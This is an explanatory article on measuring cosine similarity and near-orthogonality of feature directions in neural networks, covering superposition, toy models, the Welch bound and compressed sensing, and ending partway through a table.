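# Measuring similarity and near-orthogonality of feature directions in neural networks

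## Background: features as directions, and the dot product between them

Much of interpretability research, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, treats a concept the network has learned, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. The angle between two directions measures how much the two concepts overlap in that space. Computing the angle takes one line of arithmetic, but choosing the directions and interpreting the result are harder, since the same cosine can be negligible in one setting and striking in another.

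### Activations as sums of feature directions

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and at every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. In a transformer, the dominant architecture for language models, researchers usually take this vector from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. The vector has 4,096 entries in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (*Detecting the Disturbance*, 2025) and 5,376 in Google's Gemma 3 27B (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026). An activation vector with d entries is an arrow from the origin to a point in a d-dimensional space, called activation space.

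A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) treats a feature as a function that assigns a number to every text. For example, the number could be 1 if the text is a question and 0 if not, or it could be the text's degree of positive sentiment. On this definition, a feature's value depends only on the text, not on whether a particular network represents the feature.

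Early work looked for features in single neurons, meaning single entries of the vector. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and in the residual stream no operation singles out individual entries, so a feature may just as well lie along a direction that mixes thousands of them. Most current work therefore starts from the linear representation hypothesis. In its plain form it holds that an activation is roughly a sum of feature directions, each weighted by how strongly its feature is present:

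$$h \approx \alpha_1\phi_1 + \alpha_2\phi_2 + \dots + \alpha_m\phi_m$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector, $\phi_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's strength on this input. For a French sentence about dogs, the French and dog terms would be large and almost all the others would be zero. If $h$ is well described by this sum, adding more of $\phi_i$ to $h$ should make the model behave as if feature $i$ were more strongly present, and the dot product of $\phi_i$ with $h$ should roughly estimate $\alpha_i$. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes both properties in its definition of the hypothesis.

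The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, the vectors that a network assigns to single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". How often such arithmetic works depends a good deal on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) reports that GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, reached 75% accuracy on one collection of analogies and less than 30% on a larger one. The survey also describes a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers that used the model's activations to predict whether a square held a black or a white piece were 62% to 75% accurate. Accuracy rose to 99% when classifiers on the same model instead predicted whether the piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent.

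The claim that features are directions remains a hypothesis, and people state it in versions of very different strength. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version, which covers all features. The weak version covers only some features, and Lee and colleagues point out that it can't be refuted, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of the "some". They want every claim of linearity to name the model, layer, feature and dataset. Claims about angles should name them too, because angles depend on all four.

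The clearest counterexamples to the strong version are features that need more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the days of the week in order around a circle, which needs two dimensions. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the coordinates splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. A feature made up of latitude and longitude would be reducible, because it splits into those two numbers. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that the models use the circle to do arithmetic with weekdays.

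*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) later tested the weekday circle by nudging activations at points all around it and measuring how much the later layers changed. Nudges near a weekday had little effect, while nudges in the gaps between days had a large effect. Activations from natural web text fell into seven clusters and left the gaps empty. These results fit seven separate states arranged in a circle better than a continuous circle.

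Cosines can still make sense for features like this if each value of the feature has its own direction. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), argued that the usual wording of the hypothesis conflates the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, so that combining features means adding their vectors and intensifying a feature means scaling its vector. Olah considers linearity more fundamental, and a circle can satisfy it. Each point on the circle defines a ray from the origin, so "Tuesday" has a direction even though "day of the week" does not. Linearity may also have exceptions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) presents evidence that some features encode a coordinate along a line, in which case doubling the vector gives a different value rather than a stronger presence of the same one.

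### Dot product, cosine, projection and Gram matrix

The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results:

$$a \cdot b = a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 + \dots + a_db_d$$

The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself, $\|a\| = \sqrt{a \cdot a}$. Cosine similarity, or the cosine for short, divides the dot product by both lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

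It runs from -1 to 1, and the angle between the vectors is the angle that has this cosine. Take a = (3, 4), whose length is 5, and compare it with four other vectors in the plane:

| Vector | Its length | Dot product with a | Cosine with a | Angle | Relation to a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 10 | 50 | 1 | 0° | parallel |
| (-3, -4) | 5 | -25 | -1 | 180° | opposite |
| (4, -3) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 90° | orthogonal |
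| (5, 0) | 5 | 15 | 0.6 | about 53° | partly overlapping |

The dot product of a = (3, 4) with itself is 25. Doubling one of the two vectors to (6, 8) doubles the dot product to 50 but leaves the cosine at 1. Because the cosine doesn't depend on length, researchers usually scale feature directions to length 1, which makes the dot product equal to the cosine. Two directions are near-orthogonal when their cosine is close to 0 but not exactly 0. Angles can be misleading here because they stay fairly close to 90 degrees as the cosine rises from 0. A cosine of 0.1 corresponds to about 84 degrees, and a cosine of 0.3 to about 73.

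Projection splits one vector into a part that lies along another and a part orthogonal to it. The dot product of (5, 0) and a, divided by the length of a, is 15 / 5 = 3. The projection of (5, 0) onto a is therefore the vector of length 3 in the direction of a, which is (1.8, 2.4). The remainder is (3.2, -2.4), and its dot product with a is 0. The two parts have lengths 3 and 4, whose squares add up to 25, the squared length of (5, 0). The part along a accounts for 9/25, or 36%, of that squared length, which equals the cosine squared, 0.6². The same rule holds in any number of dimensions, so if two directions have a cosine of 0.1, the part of one that lies along the other accounts for only 1% of its squared length. Projecting an activation onto a feature direction gives the strength of the feature. Projecting onto a plane, such as the weekday plane, works in the same way.

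For more than two directions, the Gram matrix collects the dot products between every pair in one table. Rescaling three of the vectors above to length 1 gives p = (0.6, 0.8), q = (0.8, -0.6) and r = (1, 0), with this Gram matrix:

| | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| q | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| r | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

The table's diagonal holds each direction's dot product with itself. Each off-diagonal entry is the overlap between two different directions, and each pair appears twice. If the directions are the columns of a matrix $W$, the table is $W^\top W$.

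With real features, the table soon becomes too large to read, so people summarise it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that the cosines between 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B (124,750 distinct pairs) have a mean of 0.032 and a standard deviation of 0.281. The set is not near-orthogonal, even though the mean is close to zero. The standard deviation implies that many pairs have cosines of at least 0.3 in magnitude, with positive and negative values largely cancelling in the mean.

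### More features than dimensions

In the small table above, r overlaps with both p and q. Any other choice of r would also overlap with at least one of them, because a plane has room for only two mutually orthogonal directions. A d-dimensional space has room for d. In superposition, a network stores more features than its activation space has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be orthogonal. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed that networks do this by using almost-orthogonal directions, and showed small networks doing so on artificial data. The overlap causes interference, a change in one feature's readout that comes from other active features. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives a simple example with five features in a plane, their directions 72 degrees apart like the corners of a regular pentagon. When two neighbouring features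 are both present at strength 1, projecting the activation onto either direction returns 1.31 rather than 1. An error of that size is tolerable as long as few features are active at once.

Superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models. Barez and colleagues note that neurons can respond to unrelated things for other reasons, and that the methods used to extract interpretable directions can find them even where there is no superposition. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) presents two explanations for why the vectors for independent features are not orthogonal. Elhage and colleagues attribute this to the model having too many features for the available dimensions. Park, Choe and Veitch argue instead that the ordinary dot product is only one possible inner product, or rule for multiplying two vectors into a number, and that the vectors may be orthogonal under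 a better-chosen one.

### Where the directions come from

Researchers have to estimate a network's feature directions because the network does not come with a list of them. Most of the vectors they compare come from three methods.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to reconstruct another network's activations, using only a few directions at a time from a large learned dictionary. Training needs no labels and can yield millions of directions at once, but people or other models must then infer what each direction means from the texts that activate it.

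A linear probe is a classifier that researchers fit to activations with known labels, such as "French" and "not French". Its weight vector is a direction whose dot product with an activation predicts the label. This vector may differ from the one the feature adds to the activation.

A difference-in-means vector is the mean activation on examples with a property minus the mean on examples without it. A refusal direction, for instance, is the mean over requests that a model refuses minus the mean over requests that it complies with. The vector depends on the comparison group. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) distinguishes subtracting the opposite (positive minus negative sentiment) from subtracting an absence (positive sentiment minus a reference set without it), and in general these give different vectors. Raw activations, with nothing subtracted, have a large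 component in common, and *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) warns that this component dominates their cosine similarities.

Any of these vectors can serve for steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

### The order of decisions

A measurement of similarity involves six decisions, and a mistake in an early one carries through to the rest.

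1. Pick the vector for each feature. Different methods can give different directions for what looks like the same concept.
2. Pick the inner product, either the ordinary dot product or one that first rescales activation space, as whitening does.
3. Compute the cosine, the projection or the whole Gram matrix.
4. Compare the result with a baseline, such as unrelated features or random directions.
5. Interpret it, for the model, layer and data at hand.
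6. Test the interpretation by intervention. A direction that predicts a feature may only correlate with what the model uses, and no angle can settle that.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether positions between two weekdays on the weekday circle encode the time of day. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences like "It was {time} on {day}", covering 22 hours and all seven days, and took the activation at the weekday token. Principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular axes along which data vary most, put clock time on the first axis and the weekday circle in the plane of the second and third. The main clock-time axis was at 88 degrees to that plane. Principal components are perpendicular by construction, so the near-right angle is weak evidence. The clean separation of the two properties is stronger evidence. Differences between hours accounted for 99% of the variance on the first axis,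 and differences between weekdays accounted for 96% of the variance in the plane.

A small overlap remained. Late hours shifted the activation around the circle towards the next day, and early hours towards the previous one, by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases with nothing to do with time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size, so the shifts may not be a code for the time of day. Gupta and colleagues then steered the model on sentences that stop just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation along the circle hardly changed the predicted hour, but a push of the same size along the part of the late-minus-early difference that lies off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

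## What overlap between directions costs a network

A single small overlap, like the one between clock time and the weekday plane, hardly matters. But a large model may have many features active at once, and each one that overlaps with a given direction changes the readout along that direction.

### How interference adds up

Suppose an activation is exactly a sum of feature directions of length 1, $h = \alpha_1\phi_1 + \dots + \alpha_m\phi_m$. Reading feature $i$ means taking the dot product of $\phi_i$ with $h$. The dot product distributes over the sum, and $\phi_i \cdot \phi_i = 1$, so

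$$\phi_i \cdot h = \alpha_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_j\,(\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)$$

The first term is the value the readout should return. The rest is interference, which is the sum of every other feature's strength times its cosine with direction $i$. Suppose "this text is in French" has strength 1, and its direction has cosines of 0.1, -0.05 and 0.8 with three other features, whose strengths are 2, 1 and 0. The readout is 1 + 0.2 - 0.05 + 0 = 1.15. The feature with the largest cosine adds no interference because it is absent.

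Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) generalize the formula in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Their version lets the readout use a vector other than $\phi_i$, in which case the relevant overlaps are between that vector and the other features' directions. It also adds a term for any part of the activation that no feature accounts for.

### Why sparsity, ReLU and a negative bias help

Features are sparse when only a few of them are active on any one input. Sparsity leaves fewer terms in the sum, but it helps much more when combined with a nonlinear readout. This is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

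Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two independent features share a single dimension and point in opposite directions, so $h = \alpha_1 - \alpha_2$. Each feature is present (1) with probability $p$ and otherwise absent (0). The readouts are $h$ for the first feature and $-h$ for the second.

| Features present | h | The two readouts | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
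| first only | 1 | 1, -1 | 1, 0 |
| second only | -1 | -1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| both | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Only the last row is wrong after ReLU, and it occurs with probability $p^2$. The squared error in that row is 1 for each feature, so the expected total is $2p^2$. If the network instead gives the whole dimension to the first feature and always outputs 0 for the second, the expected squared error is $p$. At $p$ = 0.05, the expected error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without it. Sharing gives a lower error whenever $p$ is below one half.

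Without the ReLU, the network gains nothing by storing two features in one dimension. The best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. The total error equals the error from storing one feature perfectly and always predicting the other's average. Both errors shrink at the same rate as the features become rarer, so sharing has no advantage even when features are rare.

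ReLU by itself removes only negative interference. To remove small positive interference too, a network can add a negative bias to each readout before the ReLU. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with 50 features in 25 dimensions, arranged so that every pair has a cosine of 1/7 or -1/7. With six features active at strength 1, an inactive feature's readout is at most 6/7, and in their example all six active features have higher readouts than that. Subtracting 6/7 and applying ReLU therefore leaves only the six active features, and multiplying by 7/3 brings their values back to around 1.

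The bias also lowers the readouts of active features, so a weakly active feature falls below the threshold and disappears. Whether the bias works also depends on which features are active together. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that, for arrangements of this kind, a fixed set of biases identifies the right features in every possible combination only when no more than three are active.

### Toy Models of Superposition

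Earlier work on word embeddings had already suggested superposition. Elhage and colleagues could test for it directly, because they made their own data and so knew what the features were. Each input is a list of $m$ feature strengths, $\alpha = (\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_m)$. Each strength is zero with a fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $d$ dimensions and then tries to rebuild it:

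$$h = W\alpha, \qquad \hat\alpha = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W\alpha + b)$$

The columns $w_i$ of $W$ are the feature directions, now of any length, and $W^\top W$ is their Gram matrix. Each rebuilt value is therefore the readout from the interference formula plus a bias, passed through ReLU. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise the average over inputs of

$$L = \sum_i I_i\,(\alpha_i - \hat\alpha_i)^2$$

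where $I_i$ is a weight for how important feature $i$ is. Nothing in this set-up tells the network to overlap its directions or to keep them apart.

One experiment used 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 30% less important than the one before. A model without a ReLU always stored the five most important features in orthogonal directions and dropped the other fifteen. The model with a ReLU did the same when features were always active, but it stored more features as they became sparser. At first, the extra features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, among the less important features. Other arrangements appeared as sparsity increased further, and eventually even the most important features shared dimensions with others.

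Opposite pairs come first because of how overlap affects the loss. When features are rare, most inputs contain at most one active feature. With a single active feature, a negative overlap adds nothing to the loss after the ReLU, while a positive overlap adds its square unless the bias removes it.

With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, pairs of features pointed in opposite directions over a wide range of sparsity. At other sparsity levels, many features formed other small regular shapes, such as triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. The shapes often lay in mutually orthogonal subspaces, so a feature interfered only with the others in its own shape.

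### Three ways to measure the overlap

To describe these arrangements, Elhage and colleagues used three quantities. The length $\|w_i\|$ shows whether the network stores the feature at all: it is near 1 for stored features and near 0 for dropped ones. The summed squared projection of the other features onto direction $i$ measures how crowded that direction is:

$$\sum_{j \neq i} (\phi_i \cdot w_j)^2$$

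Here $\phi_i$ is $w_i$ scaled to length 1. The sum is 0 if the feature is orthogonal to all others. At 1 or more, some group of other features can drive the readout as strongly as the feature itself can. Feature dimensionality combines the two, and gives the share of a dimension that a feature has to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

The sum in the denominator includes $j = i$, so for directions of length 1 the dimensionality is 1 divided by (1 + summed squared overlap).

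| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Cosines with the others | Summed squared overlap | Dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| orthogonal | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | -0.333 | 0.333 | 0.75 |
| triangle | 3 | 2 | -0.5 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| opposite pair | 2 | 1 | -1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.309 and -0.809 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

In every row, the number of features times the dimensionality of each equals the number of dimensions. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) calls a feature's dimensionality its capacity, and proves that the capacities of all the features can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. Once they reach that limit, one feature can gain capacity only if others lose it.

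### The pentagon

In Levine's pentagon, each feature has a cosine of 0.309 with its two neighbours and -0.809 with the two features farther away. The squares are 0.095 and 0.655, and two of each add up to 1.5. Adding 1 for the feature itself gives 2.5, so its dimensionality is 1/2.5 = 0.4. The table shows the five readouts, before any bias or ReLU, for three inputs. The features are numbered in order around the circle and have strength 1 when active.

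| Active | Readout 1 | Readout 2 | Readout 3 | Readout 4 | Readout 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.309 | -0.809 | -0.809 | 0.309 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.309 | 1.309 | -0.5 | -1.618 | -0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | -0.5 | -0.5 |

When only one feature is active, the summed squared overlap of 1.5 overstates the harm, because 1.31 of it comes from negative cosines, which ReLU removes. The bias then only has to cancel the neighbours' overlap of 0.309. In the trained pentagon, the biases are slightly negative, and the vectors are a little longer than 1 to compensate. For instance, a length of 1.2 with a bias of -0.447 would return 1 for a lone feature at strength 1 and 0 for its neighbours. At strength 0.5, the same settings would return 0.28 for the feature, so the correction is exact at only one strength.

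When features 1 and 3 are both active, the readout for feature 2, which is absent, is three times as large as the readouts for the two that are present. Lowering all five readouts by the same amount can't fix that. The pentagon is a good arrangement only because such inputs are rare. Elhage and colleagues obtained it with each feature active on 5% of inputs. At that rate, about 77% of inputs have no active feature, 20% have one and 2% have two or more. When they made one feature more frequent, the other four moved away from it. When they instead made that feature rare enough, the network stopped representing it and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs.

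### A hundred active features in 4,096 dimensions

Large models have thousands of dimensions, and there the overlaps behave more like random noise. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages 0 and has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, for reasons the next section gives. For $d$ = 4,096 that is 1/64, or about 0.016. Suppose that 100 other features are active at strength 1. Each adds one such cosine to the readout, and since the terms are independent their variances add:

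$$\text{variance} = \frac{100}{4096} \approx 0.024, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{10}{64} \approx 0.16$$

A feature at strength 1 would then usually read between 0.84 and 1.16. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) uses the same approximation for the toy model. Its noise variance is the number of active features times their mean squared strength, divided by roughly the number of dimensions. Unequal strengths therefore increase the noise. If the 100 strengths were spread evenly between 0 and 2, still averaging 1, the standard deviation would rise to 0.18.

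The number of stored features affects how often the noise causes a mistake, though it hardly enters the calculation above. An inactive feature exceeds a threshold of 0.5, which is 3.2 standard deviations above zero, about 0.07% of the time. With 100,000 stored features, that gives roughly 70 false alarms alongside the 100 active features. With 25 active features, the standard deviation halves to 0.08 and false alarms almost never occur. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved more generally that if the directions are well spread out and features are active at random, a threshold near one half recovers exactly the right set with high probability, as long as the number of active features is well below $d/\log m$.

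The guarantee is much weaker if it has to cover every combination of features, because the overlaps may not cancel. If all 100 cosines were 1/64 with the same sign, the interference would be 1.56 instead of about 0.16, and 32 such features would be enough to raise an inactive one to the threshold. In the worst case, the limit on how many features can be active at once is on the order of $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 here.

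An attacker can deliberately look for combinations of features that interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues changed inputs to their toy models by up to a tenth of the average input length, spreading the change over many features so that the overlaps added up. As superposition formed, the models became more than three times as vulnerable to these attacks, and their vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how far superposition explains such attacks on real networks, for which there are other good theories.

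A network can also avoid interference by dropping features. Guo and colleagues trained the toy model on 10,000 equally frequent features, with 50 active on average, and varied the network's width (its number of dimensions). Small networks kept some features at nearly full length and shrank the rest to almost nothing, although all the features mattered equally. Larger networks kept all 10,000. Dropping a feature adds the same loss at any width, while keeping it adds less loss as the width grows. The width above which keeping every feature gives the lowest loss grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features. Beyond that width, doubling the dimensions about halves the loss, and doubling the number of active features nearly quadruples it.

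### From toy models to large ones

The interference formula holds for any activation that is a sum of directions, in a model of any size. The polygon arrangements are much less robust. Elhage and colleagues thought them almost "too elegant to be true" and at least partly specific to their set-up. Other researchers, including some at DeepMind and OpenAI, reproduced the basic results, but small changes to the set-up alter the geometry. When Scherlis and colleagues replaced the ReLU with squaring, the features formed one large, loosely ordered block instead of many small shapes. Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved the case of two features in one dimension with no bias. He found that if both features are important and often active, the best solution can point them in the same direction instead of opposite directions.

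The toy data are also simpler than language. Their features are mostly independent, whereas related features in a real model may overlap in ways that help. The toy loss penalises every error in every feature, while a language model's loss depends only on its next-token predictions, so an error that affects no later layer does not increase that loss.

Some evidence comes from large models. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that turns the final activation into predictions. The mean squared cosine between these directions was roughly inversely proportional to the number of dimensions, as the toy model predicts. Random directions would show the same trend, so this is weak evidence that training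 arranged the token directions to limit interference. Tokens are also only a small part of what a model represents. The loss provides stronger evidence, because the part that depends on model size fell with the number of dimensions at nearly the same rate, with a fitted exponent of 0.91 compared with 1 in the toy model. But Liu and colleagues note that wider models are usually deeper too, and that depth should also lower the loss.

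For a real model, the figure of 0.16 depends on the number of active features, which nobody can count directly, and on the assumption that the cosines average zero. If they averaged 0.01 instead, 100 active features would add 1 to every readout, six times the random spread. A bias could subtract that amount, but only if the number of active features stayed about the same from one input to the next.

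## How many nearly orthogonal directions fit in a space

The estimate for a hundred active features used the standard deviation of the cosine between two random directions, which is about $1/\sqrt{d}$. The distribution of this cosine also shows how many nearly orthogonal directions fit in a space. Even if the directions fit, whether a network can read its features back from them depends on how many features are active at once and on the kind of readout.

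### Cosines between random directions

If two directions in $d$ dimensions are chosen independently and uniformly at random, the cosine of the angle between them has mean 0 and variance exactly $1/d$. Rotating the coordinates so that the first direction lies along the first axis doesn't change the angle, so the cosine equals the first entry of the second unit vector. That entry is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its mean is 0. The squares of all $d$ entries add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages $1/d$. Because the mean is 0, this average is the variance.

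Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the full probability density of the cosine $c$:

$$g(c) = \frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma((d-1)/2)}\,(1-c^2)^{(d-3)/2}$$

The fraction in front only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. In three dimensions the exponent is 0, so every cosine from -1 to 1 is equally likely. For large $d$, the last factor is close to $e^{-dc^2/2}$, a bell curve with variance $1/d$.

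| Dimensions | Standard deviation of the cosine | Chance that it exceeds 0.1 in magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.577 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 32% |
| 768 | 0.036 | 0.6% |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | about 1 in 7 billion |

The last column falls so fast because the tails of the distribution shrink exponentially. A convenient bound is

$$P(|\cos| \ge c) \le 2e^{-dc^2/2}$$

Garg and colleagues derive this bound for random directions whose entries are all $1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$. For a cosine of 0.1 in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is about 1 in 390 million. The true probability is lower, but the bound's simple form makes it useful for counting directions.

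### Why the number can grow exponentially

Now draw $m$ random directions and ask whether any two have a cosine of $c$ or more in magnitude. There are fewer than $m^2/2$ pairs, and the chance that at least one pair fails is no more than the sum of the pairs' separate chances, so it is below $m^2e^{-dc^2/2}$. If this number is at most 1, some draw must succeed, which means that a suitable arrangement exists. That holds for every $m$ up to

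$$m = e^{dc^2/4}$$

Edmonds (2024), in *Random Superposition*, reaches the same formula. The table shows how many directions it guarantees.

| Largest cosine allowed | In 4,096 dimensions | In 8,192 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13 | 167 |
| 0.1 | 28,000 | 780 million |
| 0.2 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10³⁵ |

Doubling the number of dimensions squares the count if the allowed cosine stays fixed. In the first row, the formula guarantees only 13 directions in a space that has room for 4,096 exactly orthogonal ones, because $dc^2$ is too small for the exponential to grow large. The formula is also conservative. In 4,096 dimensions, one can draw about 100,000 random directions before the chance that some pair has a cosine above 0.1 reaches 50%.

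### The Welch bound

When features far outnumber dimensions, even a carefully chosen set of directions can't have much less overlap on average than random directions. This limit comes from a 1974 paper by L. R. Welch on signals for communication systems.

Datta, Howard and Cochran (2009), in *Geometry of the Welch Bounds*, prove it from the Gram matrix of $m$ directions of length 1. The proof uses the matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches space along a set of perpendicular axes. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, which is $m$. At most $d$ of them are nonzero, because the directions lie in a $d$-dimensional space. Their squares add up to the sum of all the squared entries in the matrix. For a fixed total, a sum of squares is smallest when the total is spread evenly. Here that means $d$ eigenvalues of $m/d$, whose squares add up to $m^2/d$. Subtracting the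 $m$ ones on the diagonal leaves the overlaps between different directions:

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{m^2}{d} - m$$

Dividing by $m$ shows that the summed squared overlap of a feature is at least $m/d - 1$ on average. The pentagon, with five features in two dimensions, has exactly this minimum, 1.5. The triangle, the tetrahedron and the opposite pair also reach their minimums.

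Dividing once more by $m - 1$, the number of other features, gives a lower limit on the mean squared cosine. Its square root is the limit on the root-mean-square (RMS) cosine:

$$\text{RMS cosine} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}}$$

The largest cosine in the set can't be smaller than this either, since a maximum is never below an average.

For $m$ random feature directions in $d$ dimensions, the expected mean squared cosine is $1/d$, which is $(m-1)/(m-d)$ times the lowest possible value. With twice as many features as dimensions, the RMS cosine is 41% above its lowest possible value. With ten times as many it is 5% above, and with a hundred times as many it is 0.5% above.

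Learned directions that come close to the Welch bound are therefore not evidence that training arranged them well. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) compared random sets with 40 matrices from released models and SAEs, measuring the mean squared overlap under the best linear readout for each set. The random sets were within 0.05% of the bound, while the learned ones were 0.6% to 20% away from it.

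### A million random directions in 4,096 dimensions

Take a million random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, or about 244 per dimension.

| Quantity | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible RMS cosine (Welch bound) | 0.01559 | 89.1° |
| RMS cosine of the random directions | 0.01563 | 89.1° |
| One direction and its nearest neighbour, on average | 0.076 | 85.6° |
| The closest pair in the whole set | 0.109 | 83.7° |

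A given direction's cosine with its nearest neighbour is the largest of 999,999 random cosines. The largest of that many draws from a bell curve is on average about 4.86 standard deviations above the mean, which here gives a cosine of 4.86/64, or 0.076. The closest pair has the largest of about 500 billion cosines, which is typically about 7 standard deviations above the mean. Cai and colleagues derived the distribution of this maximum, and their formula gives a median of 0.109. Two directions chosen in advance are very unlikely to have a cosine as large as 0.1, but the full set should contain about 70 pairs with a cosine at least that large in magnitude.

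Random directions are within 0.2% of the best possible on the RMS measure, but their closest pair has a cosine seven times the Welch limit. Careful arrangement can lower this maximum cosine. For example, one can combine the 4,096 coordinate axes with 4,096 mutually orthogonal directions whose entries are all 1/64 or -1/64. Each added direction has a cosine of 1/64 or -1/64 with every axis, so no two of these 8,192 directions have a cosine above 0.016. The closest pair among 8,192 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.086.

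### Reading features back: compressed sensing

Small cosines between pairs do not guarantee that features can be recovered from a network's activations. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. These are as spread out as three directions in a plane can be, but they add up to zero. An input with all three features equally active therefore gives the same activation as an input with none, so no readout can distinguish the two.

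About $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions, up to a constant factor, are enough for a network to store $m$ features and recover their strengths whenever at most $k$ are active. Researchers in compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, showed this in the 2000s for decoders that may use any method.

A counting argument explains the form of this expression. There are about $2^{1468}$ ways to choose 100 active features out of a million, so storing the choice as a list of zeros and ones takes at least 1,469 entries. In general, storing which $k$ of $m$ features are active takes roughly $k\log_2(m/k)$ entries plus a smaller term proportional to $k$. Activations are real numbers and could in principle hold more than one bit per entry, but the counting argument shows why the total number of features enters only through its logarithm.

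The standard decoder, basis pursuit, finds the list of feature strengths that produces the observed activation exactly and has the smallest sum of absolute values. Suppose three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and only the third is active, at strength 1. The activation is then (0.6, 0.8). Its dot products with the three directions are 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so all three features appear to be present. Basis pursuit correctly returns only the third feature, because using it alone gives a sum of 1, while producing the same activation from the first two gives 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4.

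This works for every combination of up to $k$ features if the directions satisfy restricted isometry, which means that turning a list of strengths into an activation roughly preserves the list's length whenever at most $2k$ strengths are nonzero. The limit is $2k$ because two lists with $k$ active features each can differ in up to $2k$ places. If two different lists gave the same activation, their difference would give zero, so its length would not be preserved. In the version of the theorem that Levine quotes, recovery is exact if the squared length changes by a factor between 0.29 and 1.71. Random directions meet this condition with high probability once there are enough dimensions.

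### The price of a linear readout

Basis pursuit solves an optimisation problem for each activation. A neural network layer or a linear probe starts by computing a set of dot products, which is much simpler. Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions are necessary if the readout has to be linear.

Garg and colleagues give each feature two vectors. When a feature is present, it adds its representation vector $a_i$, scaled by the feature's strength, to the activation $h$. The probe vector $b_i$ reads that strength through the dot product $b_i \cdot h$. All strengths lie between -1 and 1, and every readout must be within $\varepsilon$ of the true strength for every combination of up to $k$ active features. They proved that about $k^2\log m$ dimensions are enough for $m$ features, and that about $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ are necessary. Both bounds omit factors that depend on $\varepsilon$.

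The table evaluates the three expressions for a million features, using natural logarithms and leaving out all constants. Its entries show how the requirements grow and are not actual widths.

| Active features | Any decoder, sufficient | Linear readout, necessary | Linear readout, sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
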